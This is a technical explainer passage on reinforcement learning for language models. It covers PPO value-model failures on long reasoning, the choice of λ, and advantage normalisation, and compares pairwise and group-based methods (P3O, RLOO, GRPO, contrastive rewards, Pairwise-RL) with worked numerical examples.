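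That prediction has to include the prompt shift. Suppose the reward model scored every answer to this prompt one point lower. If the value model has learned this, its predictions also fall by one and the advantages don't change. If it hasn't, the last δ falls from 0.15 to −0.85, and the advantages become −0.488, −0.598 and −0.85. PPO would then make the same response less likely, even though people's preferences between the answers haven't changed.

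At λ = 1 this mistake only adds noise, as a badly chosen baseline would, and PPO still pushes worse answers down further than better ones. With λ below 1 it also biases the update. Missing a shift of c adds λ^k · c to the advantage of a token with k tokens after it, so the error depends on how soon the response ends. A missed negative shift favours longer responses because it makes an early ending look worse than a late one, and a missed positive shift favours shorter responses.

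### How value models fail on long reasoning

Value models can fail badly even when rewards have a fixed scale and no arbitrary shift, as they do when a program checks mathematics answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5 32B, without a KL penalty, to solve competition problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Under ordinary PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and less accurate. Yuan and colleagues blame this on two practices that developers had carried over from RLHF.

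The value model can start as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores that rise as the text grows. But a value model should predict the final reward from any point in the response, so its predictions shouldn't rise merely because the response is getting longer.

If a five-token response earns 0.5, and the policy also earns 0.5 on average from every point along it, all five advantages should be zero. But if the value model's estimates start at 0.1 and rise by 0.1 per token, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives advantages of 0.371, 0.285, 0.195, 0.1 and 0. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their run, with early tokens getting the most undeserved credit, and traced the shrinking responses to it.

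The other habit is to use λ = 0.95 for the value model's targets. The final reward's weight in the target then shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end of the response. A hundred tokens from the end, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so early in a long response the value model trains almost entirely on its own predictions.

The proposed repair, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. Before policy training begins, the value model trains on responses from the frozen policy, with the actual final reward as its target. During the main run, the value model's targets still use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. GRPO, which replaces the value model with a baseline computed from other responses to the same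 prompt, scored 35.8%.

The policy's score also depended on the amount of value pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value model overfitted during the longest pretraining.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), from the same ByteDance team, added five more changes in *VAPO* and then removed all seven one at a time.

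| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without adjusting λ to response length | 45 |
| Without a separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

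Removing value pretraining alone eliminates nearly all the gain, so the other six changes help little if the value model starts out wrong. The full method scored 60 or 61 in each of three runs, which suggests that even the smaller drops from removing other changes are not due to chance.

RLHF can still work when the value model starts from the reward model, as it did for OpenAI's summarisation models and InstructGPT. Their responses were far shorter than a reasoning chain, so the errors had fewer tokens over which to build up. Even so, pretraining the value model is a precaution that takes little compute, because the policy doesn't change during this step.

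### Choosing λ for long responses

The best λ for the policy is less clear. With the value model's target fixed at λ = 1, Yuan and colleagues got AIME scores of 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1, so a little bootstrapping clearly helped. The AIME results for λ = 1 are identical to those listed for VC-PPO without a separate λ. Comparing VC-PPO with and without a separate λ therefore seems to show how much noisy advantages hurt the policy. It provides little evidence about what happens when the reward signal fades in the value model's targets.

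A fixed λ of 0.95 also carries the final reward back about 20 tokens whatever the response's length, so it covers a smaller share of longer responses. *VAPO* instead sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl) for a response of l tokens, with α = 0.05, so that the reward reaches back over roughly the last 5% of the response. This gives a λ of 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000. The first token's direct share of the final reward is still only about e^(−1/α), or two billionths, so its advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. This explains why the quality of those predictions mattered so much.

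Later work passes more of the final reward back to early tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses α = 0.4, so about 8% of the final reward reaches the first token. In the paper's tests on a small set of problems, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on new problems then declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline, but learning was slower. *T1* (2026), which trained a model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, used λ = 1 throughout.

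The disagreement makes sense if the best λ depends on the run. Bootstrapping helps when the batch is small and the value model is good. A large batch already averages out much of the noise, so the value model's errors are the larger problem.

### Keeping the value model accurate

A value model that starts well can still fall behind as the policy changes, so developers usually give it a higher learning rate. Yuan and colleagues used twice the policy's rate, Qi and colleagues used ten times and *T1* used fifteen times. The usual measure of the value model's accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 when the predictions match their targets and 0 when they are no better than a constant. In *T1*'s exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11. A value of −39 means that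 the variance of the errors is 40 times that of the targets.

High explained variance can also mislead. Qi and colleagues saw it approach 1 in an unstable run. Their targets used λ = 0.99, so they contained the value model's own earlier predictions, which were easy to match. When they used the actual rewards as targets instead, training became steadier and explained variance became meaningful.

They also found that an ordinary output layer predicted values below 0 or above 1, outside the possible range for a task where the reward is always 0 or 1. Restricting the output to that range stopped the instability in their small test and improved results on a larger set of 40,300 problems. This method can't be used directly in RLHF because scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no upper or lower limit, so a developer would have to clip them first.

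In RLHF, the reward model has rarely seen responses cut off by the length limit, so its scores for them are unpredictable. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach the end marker and giving the others a fixed penalty. Some developers of reasoning models drop unfinished responses from training instead. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show that this leads to more unfinished responses if the value model isn't trained on them either. The policy then maximises its average reward among finished responses, and nothing discourages it from failing to finish. Suppose unfinished responses get a reward of 0. A policy that finishes 90% of the time and averages 0.5 when it does has an overall average of 0.45. One that finishes 10% of the time and averages 0.9 when it does has an overall average of 0.09, but it has the higher average if only finished responses count. In a run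 on open-ended coding problems, the share of unfinished responses climbed towards 100%. Training the value model on all responses and the policy only on finished ones worked best of the three options they tried.

Zhou and colleagues also show that prompts with erratic rewards can dominate the value model's training. For a single prompt, the expected squared gradient at the output layer is proportional to

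(V − E[R])² + Var(R).

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, the second prompt's squared gradients end up 16 times as large, entirely because of noise. *EasyPPO* divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. On the coding task, none of the three runs with the full recipe collapsed, while two of the three runs that changed only the treatment of unfinished responses did. However, estimating the standard deviation took 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and avoiding the need for so many is one of the attractions of a value model.

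### Normalising rewards and advantages

Developers often rescale rewards to give them a convenient mean and spread. Subtracting a constant from every score means the value model doesn't have to learn that constant. Dividing the scores changes the objective because the KL penalty is not divided too. Halving every score, for example, has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. If the code divides by a running estimate of the spread, the effective strength of the penalty changes during the run even though β is fixed.

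Many implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady when the reward scale changes, and Lambert's example code includes it as an optional step that helps stability. Qi and colleagues argue against it because a policy's advantages and updates should shrink towards zero as it approaches the best it can do. Dividing by a small standard deviation instead scales the remaining noise up to the usual size of the advantages.

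Subtracting the average can turn a token's positive advantage negative. If the three-token response were the whole batch, its advantages of 0.415, 0.353 and 0.15 would become 0.96, 0.41 and −1.38. PPO would then make the last token less likely, although the response did better than predicted. Real batches contain many thousands of tokens, so the shift is usually much smaller.

In Qi and colleagues' small test, runs with and without normalisation reached similar training rewards, but the run without it did better on new problems. On the larger set, the gain from leaving it out was modest. They recommend leaving normalisation out by default, which is reasonable when rewards range from 0 to 1. The evidence is weaker for RLHF, where a new reward model can change the scale of the scores and so the size of every update.

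### Reusing a batch

Generating responses takes a lot of computing time, which is a reason to take many gradient steps on each batch. According to Lambert, one to four steps are common, while DAPO, an open-source recipe for reasoning models, takes 16. Tülu 3 used four rounds of updates per batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and cut this to one for the 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. With a single step per batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and only the learning rate and the KL penalty limit how fast the policy changes.

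With more steps per batch, the form of the clipping matters. Limiting the probability ratio to 1.2 lets a token's probability rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but only from 0.001 to 0.0012, so useful rare tokens become more common slowly. VAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, and going back to 1.2 lowered its AIME score by 14 points. Qi and colleagues instead limit the change in the probability itself. On 1,460 problems that the model could already solve, with four steps per batch, ordinary PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed, while the run with their limit and λ = 1 stayed stable.

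Ratios can also differ from 1 before any training step. Most systems use one program to generate text and another to train the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The differences are small for one token but compound over responses of thousands of tokens. Lambert describes the usual correction, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio between the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2.

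Averaging the loss within each response before averaging over the batch gives tokens in longer responses less weight. A token gets a weight of 1/4 in a four-token response and 1/7 in a seven-token response. Training then only weakly corrects each token in a long, rambling failure. *VAPO* gives all tokens equal weight, which raised its score by 7 points.

### PPO in 2026

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned value models after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did well with GRPO. They wanted to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable predictions. Interest in value models has since revived, partly because tasks have grown longer. When a single attempt takes dozens of steps in a terminal, generating 16 attempts to get a baseline requires a lot of compute.

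Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of advantage in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Which method did better depended mostly on batch size. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. GRPO gains more from larger batches because they average out noise but can't remove the bias from errors in PPO's value model.

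Computing time follows the same pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time. The comparison somewhat favours PPO, because its value models had access to reference solutions or hidden tests that the policy did not, and GRPO cannot use such information. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

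Other recent results also suggest that a value model can be worth training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a value model learned more from the same number of samples than methods without one. Qi and colleagues matched or beat a baseline made from 16 responses per prompt while generating only one response per prompt. However, ordinary PPO is still not safe to use as it stands. When Zhou and colleagues tested PPO and three improved versions on coding, mathematics and search, each of the four collapsed on at least one task. One of the improved versions was VAPO, tested without its extra training to imitate correct answers.

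Nearly all these tests used rewards that a program could check. In the test closest to RLHF, by Qi and colleagues, a second language model graded open-ended answers against a written rubric. Their method learned faster than the 16-response baseline, which eventually caught up. A reward model trained on comparisons would be a harder test for the value model, because it would have to learn the arbitrary shift in each prompt's rewards as well as the prompt's difficulty. A baseline made from other responses to the same prompt cancels the shift without having to learn it.

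## Updating from pairs of responses instead of single scores

Human comparisons determine only the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt, but PPO uses the scores themselves. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, the responses score 2.1 and 1.4, and the value model predicted 1.5. Without the KL penalty, the advantages are 0.6 and −0.1, so PPO makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. Adding 10 to the score of every response to this prompt raises the two scores to 12.1 and 11.4 but doesn't change which response people are predicted to prefer.

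| | Advantage of the better response | Advantage of the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, value 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Shift of 10, value still 1.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Shift of 10, value 11.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Until the value model adjusts, PPO makes both responses more likely and the responses it didn't sample less likely. Clipping limits these increases, but it also hides the difference between the two responses, because both advantages are positive and PPO stops rewarding either increase at the same ratio. Subtracting the batch's average advantage doesn't solve the problem either, since it only removes a shift that all the prompts share.

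### When a prompt shift changes the update

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. It calls an algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards always produce identical policy updates from the same prompts and responses. The paper proves that PPO is not invariant if the value model starts from the same weights under both rewards.

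The proof uses the fact that, under generalised advantage estimation, a shift that the value model misses carries over into the advantages. The shift can be any number, so it can give an advantage any size and either sign.

The theorem relies heavily on its assumption about the value model. A perfect value model would cancel the shift, as in the last row of the table, so the theorem only describes updates made before the value model has learned the shift. It doesn't show that PPO ends up with a different policy. If developers start the value model as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, it probably contains much of the shift already. With λ = 1, any shift the value model hasn't learned only adds noise to the updates.

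However, a training run may use each prompt only a few times, so the value model often has to predict the shift for prompts it has hardly seen. How much this hurts PPO depends on how large the shifts are in real reward models and how easily a value model can predict them. Wu and colleagues did not measure either, and none of their experiments adds an artificial shift to test the effect on PPO.

### The pairwise policy gradient

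A different form of the policy gradient avoids the problem altogether. For a single prompt, the gradient of the average score is Σ r(y) · ∇π(y), summed over all responses. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change it, so Wu and colleagues subtract the policy's own average score:

∇J = Σ_{y₁} [ r(y₁) − Σ_{y₂} π(y₂) · r(y₂) ] · ∇π(y₁).

The probabilities π(y₂) add up to 1, so r(y₁) can move inside the inner sum:

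∇J = Σ_{y₁, y₂} π(y₂) · [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] · ∇π(y₁).

Now only the difference between two scores remains, and any prompt shift cancels. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the double sum is an average over two responses that the policy writes independently. It doesn't matter which of them comes first, so the expression can be averaged with its mirror image:

∇J = ½ · E[ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ∇log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ) ].

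In the example, the two scores differ by 0.7. The update raises the log-probability of the better response with a weight of 0.35 and lowers that of the worse response with the same weight. Adding 10 to both of the reward model's scores would not change these weights. The method doesn't require a value model, because each response serves as the other's baseline. The scores in the formula include each response's KL penalty.

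As in PPO, the formula needs a correction once the policy has moved away from the sampling policy. The correction multiplies each pair's term by ρ₁ · ρ₂, where ρ is now the probability ratio π/π_old for a whole response.

### Two ways to clip a pair

The resulting algorithm, pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), comes in two versions. One clips each response separately, much as PPO clips tokens. For the first response it maximises

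min( A · ρ₁, A · clip(ρ₁, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ), with A = (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ρ₂.

The code treats A as a constant, then does the same for the second response with the roles exchanged. With ε = 0.2, raising the better response's probability above 1.2 times its value under the sampling policy doesn't improve the objective further, and neither does lowering the worse response's probability below 0.8 times its value.

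The other version clips the pair jointly. It looks at d = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), which measures how strongly the policy favours one response over the other, and maximises

min( B · d, B · clip(d, d_old − ε, d_old + ε) ), with B = (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ρ₁ · ρ₂.

Here d_old is the value of d under the sampling policy, and B is again fixed. If the sampling policy made the better response twice as likely as the worse one, d_old is 0.69. The gradient becomes zero once d passes 0.89, which is when the better response is 2.4 times as likely as the worse one. Joint clipping does not limit a change that makes both responses more likely by the same factor, because d stays the same.

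Both versions measure changes over whole responses, so they are much stricter than PPO with the same ε. In an 80-token response, raising each token's probability by 0.23% makes the whole response 1.2 times as likely.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, with policies of about 1 and 6 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O. They also gave PPO twice as many prompts per batch, so that both methods trained on the same number of responses. Separate clipping reached slightly higher rewards on summaries, but joint clipping gave more reward for the same distance from the reference policy. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, P3O with joint clipping beat PPO 57.0% of the time and the supervised model 69.3%.

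It is hard to tell how much of this lead came from cancelling prompt shifts, because P3O also had no value model and treated each response as a single action. The policies that GPT-4 judged had also moved different distances from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 9.8 for P3O and 7.0 for PPO. P3O had gained 0.091 points of reward over the supervised model per unit of KL divergence, and PPO had gained 0.083, so most of P3O's reward advantage over PPO came with a larger departure from the reference policy.

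### More than two responses per prompt

P3O's gradient before clipping is a special case of an older method. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which dates from 2019, to RLHF. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient, here with the whole response as one action. RLOO samples k responses to a prompt and uses the average score of the others as each response's baseline:

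A_i = r(y_i) − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r(y_j).

It then averages A_i · ∇log π(y_i) over the k responses. With two responses, A₁ is r(y₁) − r(y₂) and A₂ is the same number with the opposite sign, so the average is

½ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ∇log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ).

This is the pairwise policy gradient, so P3O's own contribution is its clipping of pairs rather than the comparison itself. For larger k, A_i is the average difference between response i's score and each of the other scores, which equals response i's score minus the average of the others.

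GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, also samples a group of responses. It subtracts the group's mean μ and then divides by its standard deviation s:

A_i = (r(y_i) − μ) / s.

Every token in the response gets this same advantage, and GRPO otherwise uses PPO's clipped update. For four responses, the two methods give:

| Score | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO advantage | 1.20 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −1.20 |
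| GRPO advantage | 1.38 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −1.38 |

A prompt shift cancels in both RLOO and GRPO. GRPO's mean includes the response's own score, but this only makes its advantages (k − 1)/k times RLOO's before the division. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the four scores were ten times closer together, RLOO's advantages would be a tenth of the size and GRPO's would stay the same. With only two responses, GRPO's advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores are equal.

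Comparisons determine the scale of a Bradley-Terry model's scores. A gap of 0.7 means that a person would pick the better response 67% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means 52%. Dividing by the standard deviation, which makes sense when the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, removes this difference, so GRPO with two responses would give both gaps the same weight. GRPO also learns nothing from a group whose responses all score the same. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Sepúlveda and Ruz, 2026) therefore sampled more randomly early in training to keep the members of each group different.

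Ahmadian and colleagues compared several baselines on summaries and chatbot answers. The policies started from Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) or Llama (7 billion). The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the policies' outputs against answers from the datasets.

| Method | Baseline | Win rate on summaries | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | The other three responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
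| RLOO, 2 responses | The other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, 1 response | Average of all rewards so far | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient | A learned prediction at each token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Value model | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The PPO results are a weak baseline. PPO's chat answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong.

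The REINFORCE results are more useful for judging how much prompt shifts matter. REINFORCE's baseline is an average over all prompts, so it can't cancel a shift on a particular prompt. Yet REINFORCE did at least as well as the method with a learned baseline, which could cancel such a shift. Either the shifts were small or the learned baseline had failed to learn them. RLOO, which replaces the overall average with the score of one other response to the same prompt, raised the win rate by 3.5 to 9.7 points. Some of this gain may come from cancelling shifts, but RLOO also used twice as many responses per training step.

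Sepúlveda and Ruz compared P3O, GRPO and PPO on route planning. The task involves no language, and its reward has no arbitrary shift because it is the negative length of the route. On tours of 100 stops, the average lengths were 8.20 for GRPO, 8.41 for P3O and 8.97 for PPO. When vehicles also had limited capacity, the averages were 16.78 for GRPO, 18.47 for P3O and 19.54 for PPO, and P3O's results varied more between its two runs than GRPO's did. PPO's value model had to predict the length of a route from the map alone. A baseline from the same map has an advantage even without an arbitrary shift, because some maps need longer routes.

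### Weighting the comparisons

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, object that GRPO's group mean throws away information about how each response compares with each of the others. Their method replaces it with all the pairwise comparisons, weighted by how likely the policy finds each response:

A_i = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} (r(y_i) − r(y_j)) · σ( (log π(y_i) − log π(y_j)) / τ ).

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights change with differences in probability. Without the weights, this formula is RLOO's advantage, which is k/(k − 1) times GRPO's advantage before the division. Any benefit therefore has to come from the weights.

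Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer a reward of 0, and the policy makes the correct one 7.4 times as likely. With τ = 1, the advantages are 0.88 for the correct answer and −0.12 for the wrong one. If the wrong answer is instead 7.4 times as likely, the advantages are 0.12 for the correct answer and −0.88 for the wrong one. The weights therefore concentrate the update on whichever answer is already more likely.

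Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, the formula reduces only the wrong answer's contribution. The weight on the correct answer rises towards 1, so training keeps reinforcing an answer that the policy already prefers. This contradicts the paper's argument that the pair's contribution fades, which would focus training on unresolved cases. Long reasoning chains are also a problem, because the log-probabilities of whole responses can easily differ by hundreds. At the temperatures tested, most weights would then be close to 0 or 1, and a longer response, which usually has a lower total probability, would receive almost no update from comparisons with shorter ones.

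LambdaPO scored about 1 point higher than GRPO on average across mathematics and science benchmarks, in tests with two models of about 4 billion parameters each. It also rewarded responses for sharing wording with a reference solution, and in an ablation, that reward accounted for part of the gain on competition problems. The results are weak evidence that the weighted comparisons help.

### Correcting the score before PPO sees it

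A developer can also cancel the prompt shift and keep PPO. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled several answers to every prompt from the supervised model before reinforcement learning began, and scored them with the reward model. During training they subtracted the average of those scores from the score of each new response:

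r_contrastive(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ_j r(x, y_j^base).

If the supervised model's answers to the example prompt average 1.2, subtracting that average turns the scores of 2.1 and 1.4 into 0.9 and 0.2. Adding 10 to every score for the prompt also raises the average to 11.2, so the corrected scores stay the same. PPO runs as usual on the corrected scores, with its value model and a separate advantage for every token.

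Since the subtracted number is the same for all responses to a prompt, the corrected reward is equivalent to the original in Wu and colleagues' sense. It has the same best policy, and an invariant algorithm would do no better with it. If PPO does better with corrected scores, the improvement should come from making the value model's prediction task easier.

PPO with contrastive rewards beat ordinary PPO on four sets of prompts covering helpfulness, harmlessness, summaries and safety. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6 to 28 percentage points. GPT-4 judged the answers first, and three annotators decided the cases that it called a tie or judged inconsistently. This is more direct evidence than P3O's results that errors in PPO's baseline matter in practice, because the two versions of PPO differ only in the level of the rewards. However, the subtraction also removes real differences in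 difficulty between prompts, so the result can't show how much of the problem came from arbitrary shifts.

Shen and colleagues' method subtracts the same number from the reward of every response to a prompt, and this can't change which of those responses the objective favours. That counts against their further claim that the method penalises uncertain rewards from the reward model.

*Preference as Reward*, a method from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), does change the objective. It also subtracts the scores of reference answers, but then applies the sigmoid function σ to each difference and averages the results:

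r_PAR(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ_m σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_m^ref) ).

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new response to a reference answer. With reference scores of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.3, a response scoring 2.1 has estimated chances of 67%, 75% and 86%, so its reward is 0.76. A response scoring 8 gets a reward of 0.999. Its raw score is 5.9 higher but its reward is only 0.24 higher, which limits what the policy can gain by raising the score.

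The sigmoid also makes training favor consistently good answers over a mixture of excellent and poor ones. For example, one policy's responses might always score 1 point above a single reference answer, while another's score 4 points above it half the time and 1 point below it the other half. The second policy has the higher average score relative to the reference (1.5 against 1), but the first has the higher average win probability (0.73 against 0.63).

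### A judge that reads both answers

RLOO, P3O and contrastive rewards compare responses by subtracting scores that the reward model gave each one separately. *Pairwise-RL*, a method from ByteDance, instead has the model judge two responses together. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a language model on about 262,000 human comparisons to read a prompt and two responses and predict, with "yes" or "no", whether one is better than the other.

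Language models often favour an answer because of its position. To counter this, the researchers put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and added a small penalty for inconsistent judgements across the two. In tests with a smaller base model, the judge matched people's choices on 69.5% of comparisons similar to its training data, compared with 65.8% for an ordinary reward model. On less familiar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. The two were about level on RewardBench, a public benchmark that the researchers consider relatively easy.

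During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each new response y with a fixed anchor answer y* to the same prompt. The reward is the estimated probability that the new response wins, averaged over both orders:

r(y) = ½ · [ P("yes" when asked whether y beats y*) + P("no" when asked whether y* beats y) ].

If these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the reward is their average, 0.65. If the two answers are identical, the reward is 0.5, because the "yes" and "no" probabilities for the same input add up to 1. PPO then maximises this win probability with the usual KL penalty.

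#### Choosing the anchor

Xu and colleagues call the anchor the "ground truth", but no person wrote or checked it. They sampled several answers from the supervised model and kept the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. The choice affected the trained policy's average score on an internal set of benchmarks:

| Anchor | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
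| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

A better anchor leaves the policy more room to improve. A small gain in the quality of the policy's response changes its win probability most when the response and the anchor are about equally good. If the response is already 3 points better than the anchor on a Bradley-Terry scale, the same gain has less than a fifth of that effect. The decline after 30 answers may come from the reward model that picks the anchors, since it is more likely to overrate a bad answer when there are more to choose from.

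The bad anchors did surprisingly well. Xu and colleagues suggest that the worst of five answers is consistently poor, while the quality of a single random answer varies, so the same win probability means different things for different prompts. A fixed anchor thus removes the reward model's arbitrary shift but introduces a new difference in level between prompts, which the value model has to predict. However, the differences between the scores are small, and the comparison doesn't include repeated runs.

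#### What the value model may see

The reward depends on the anchor, but the policy doesn't receive the anchor as input when it generates a response. The researchers tried two designs for the value model. In one, the value model's input is the prompt, the anchor and the response so far, which gives it the same information as the judge. They worried that this would bias training, because the value model would base its estimates on information the policy doesn't have.

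The worry seems overstated. The anchor is chosen before the policy generates its response and doesn't depend on the next token, so using it in the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The value model also trains on rewards from responses the policy generated without access to the anchor, so it doesn't predict rewards as if the policy could copy the anchor.

In the other design, the value model doesn't receive the anchor as input. The researchers first trained an ordinary reward model to make the difference between its scores for the response and the anchor match the judge's win probability. They then used this model's scores as the value model's targets. The version that included the anchor as input did better on five of six skills, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8) and coding (18.9 against 15.8), and was slightly worse at following instructions.

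Xu and colleagues blame information lost when the ordinary reward model was trained to imitate the judge. Another possible cause is an arbitrary shift in the scores for each prompt. The imitation training fixes only the difference between two scores, but their formula for the value model's target uses the response's score without subtracting the anchor's. If the code did the same, it reintroduced this shift. They don't report testing the simplest alternative, hiding the anchor from the value model and training it directly on the win probabilities.

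With a 70-billion-parameter policy, *Pairwise-RL* averaged 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. It scored 4.0 points higher than PPO on KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, and 3.0 points higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 1.5 points lower on a coding benchmark. The two runs used different judges as well as different rewards, so the gain may come from *Pairwise-RL*'s more accurate judge and not from comparing each response with an anchor.

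#### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge that reads both answers can represent cyclic preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no set of scores can. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026), preferences reduce to differences between scores exactly when the margin by which A beats C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning meet this condition. A cycle can't meet it, because if A beats B and B beats C, the condition requires A to beat C.

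*Pairwise-RL* loses this ability because it uses a fixed anchor. In the cycle where two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the raters as a group have no favourite. The response the policy learns to write then depends on the anchor. With A as the anchor, C has the highest win probability, so the policy learns to write C. With B as the anchor it learns to write A, and with C as the anchor it learns to write B.

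The alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, that policy writes each answer a third of the time. Colaço Carr and colleagues report that such methods have consistently outperformed reward maximisation on short tasks but are inefficient on long ones. They prove that the problem remains tractable over long interactions if the preferences concern individual steps instead of whole histories. Their proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, which is far from the conditions of training a language model.

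### The case for single scores

Judging pairs can take a lot of computation, because the number of judgements needed to compare all pairs of n responses grows with n². A knockout tournament reduces this to roughly n log n, and comparing every response with one reference reduces it to n. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a judge on human comparisons to write a short critique of a single response and then score it. For eight responses to a prompt, this judge needed 8 evaluations, while a competing pairwise judge that compared each response with four others needed 32.

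Their judge was nearly as accurate as a pairwise judge of the same size trained on the same data, averaging 77.1% on two benchmarks against 77.7%. A Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 71.6%. In a reinforcement learning run, their judge took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for a pairwise judge. This saved 61 hours, more than the 22 extra hours needed to train it. These results count against pairwise judges but not against pairwise updates, because once a reward model has scored eight responses, RLOO can compute all 28 differences between them with almost no extra computation.

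The objection to pairwise updates is that they don't assign credit to individual tokens. RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, and P3O treats the whole response as one action. If a response contains one bad sentence, the update also lowers the probability of the good sentences. Xu and colleagues criticize P3O for this and kept PPO's value model for that reason.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary in RLHF because the reward model only scores finished responses. In their tests, REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action, did slightly better than the token-level method on all three tasks. PPO's reward also fell steadily as λ decreased from 1 to 0 and PPO relied more on the value model's intermediate predictions. Removing PPO's clipping made little difference because clipping affected less than 5%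 of the loss on average.

These results come from summaries and chat answers that averaged about a hundred tokens or fewer. In more recent terminal tasks, where one attempt takes dozens of steps, PPO with a value model beat GRPO at smaller batch sizes. Assigning credit to individual tokens probably matters more there, because a single mistake can ruin a long, otherwise good attempt.

PPO also needs only one response per prompt, so the same amount of compute covers more prompts. Using the scores of other responses as the baseline adds their noise to the advantage. If scores for a prompt have a variance of s², subtracting a perfect prediction of their average leaves the variance of the advantages at s². With RLOO and k responses per prompt, it is s² · k/(k − 1), which is twice as large for two responses, a third larger for four and 7% larger for sixteen.

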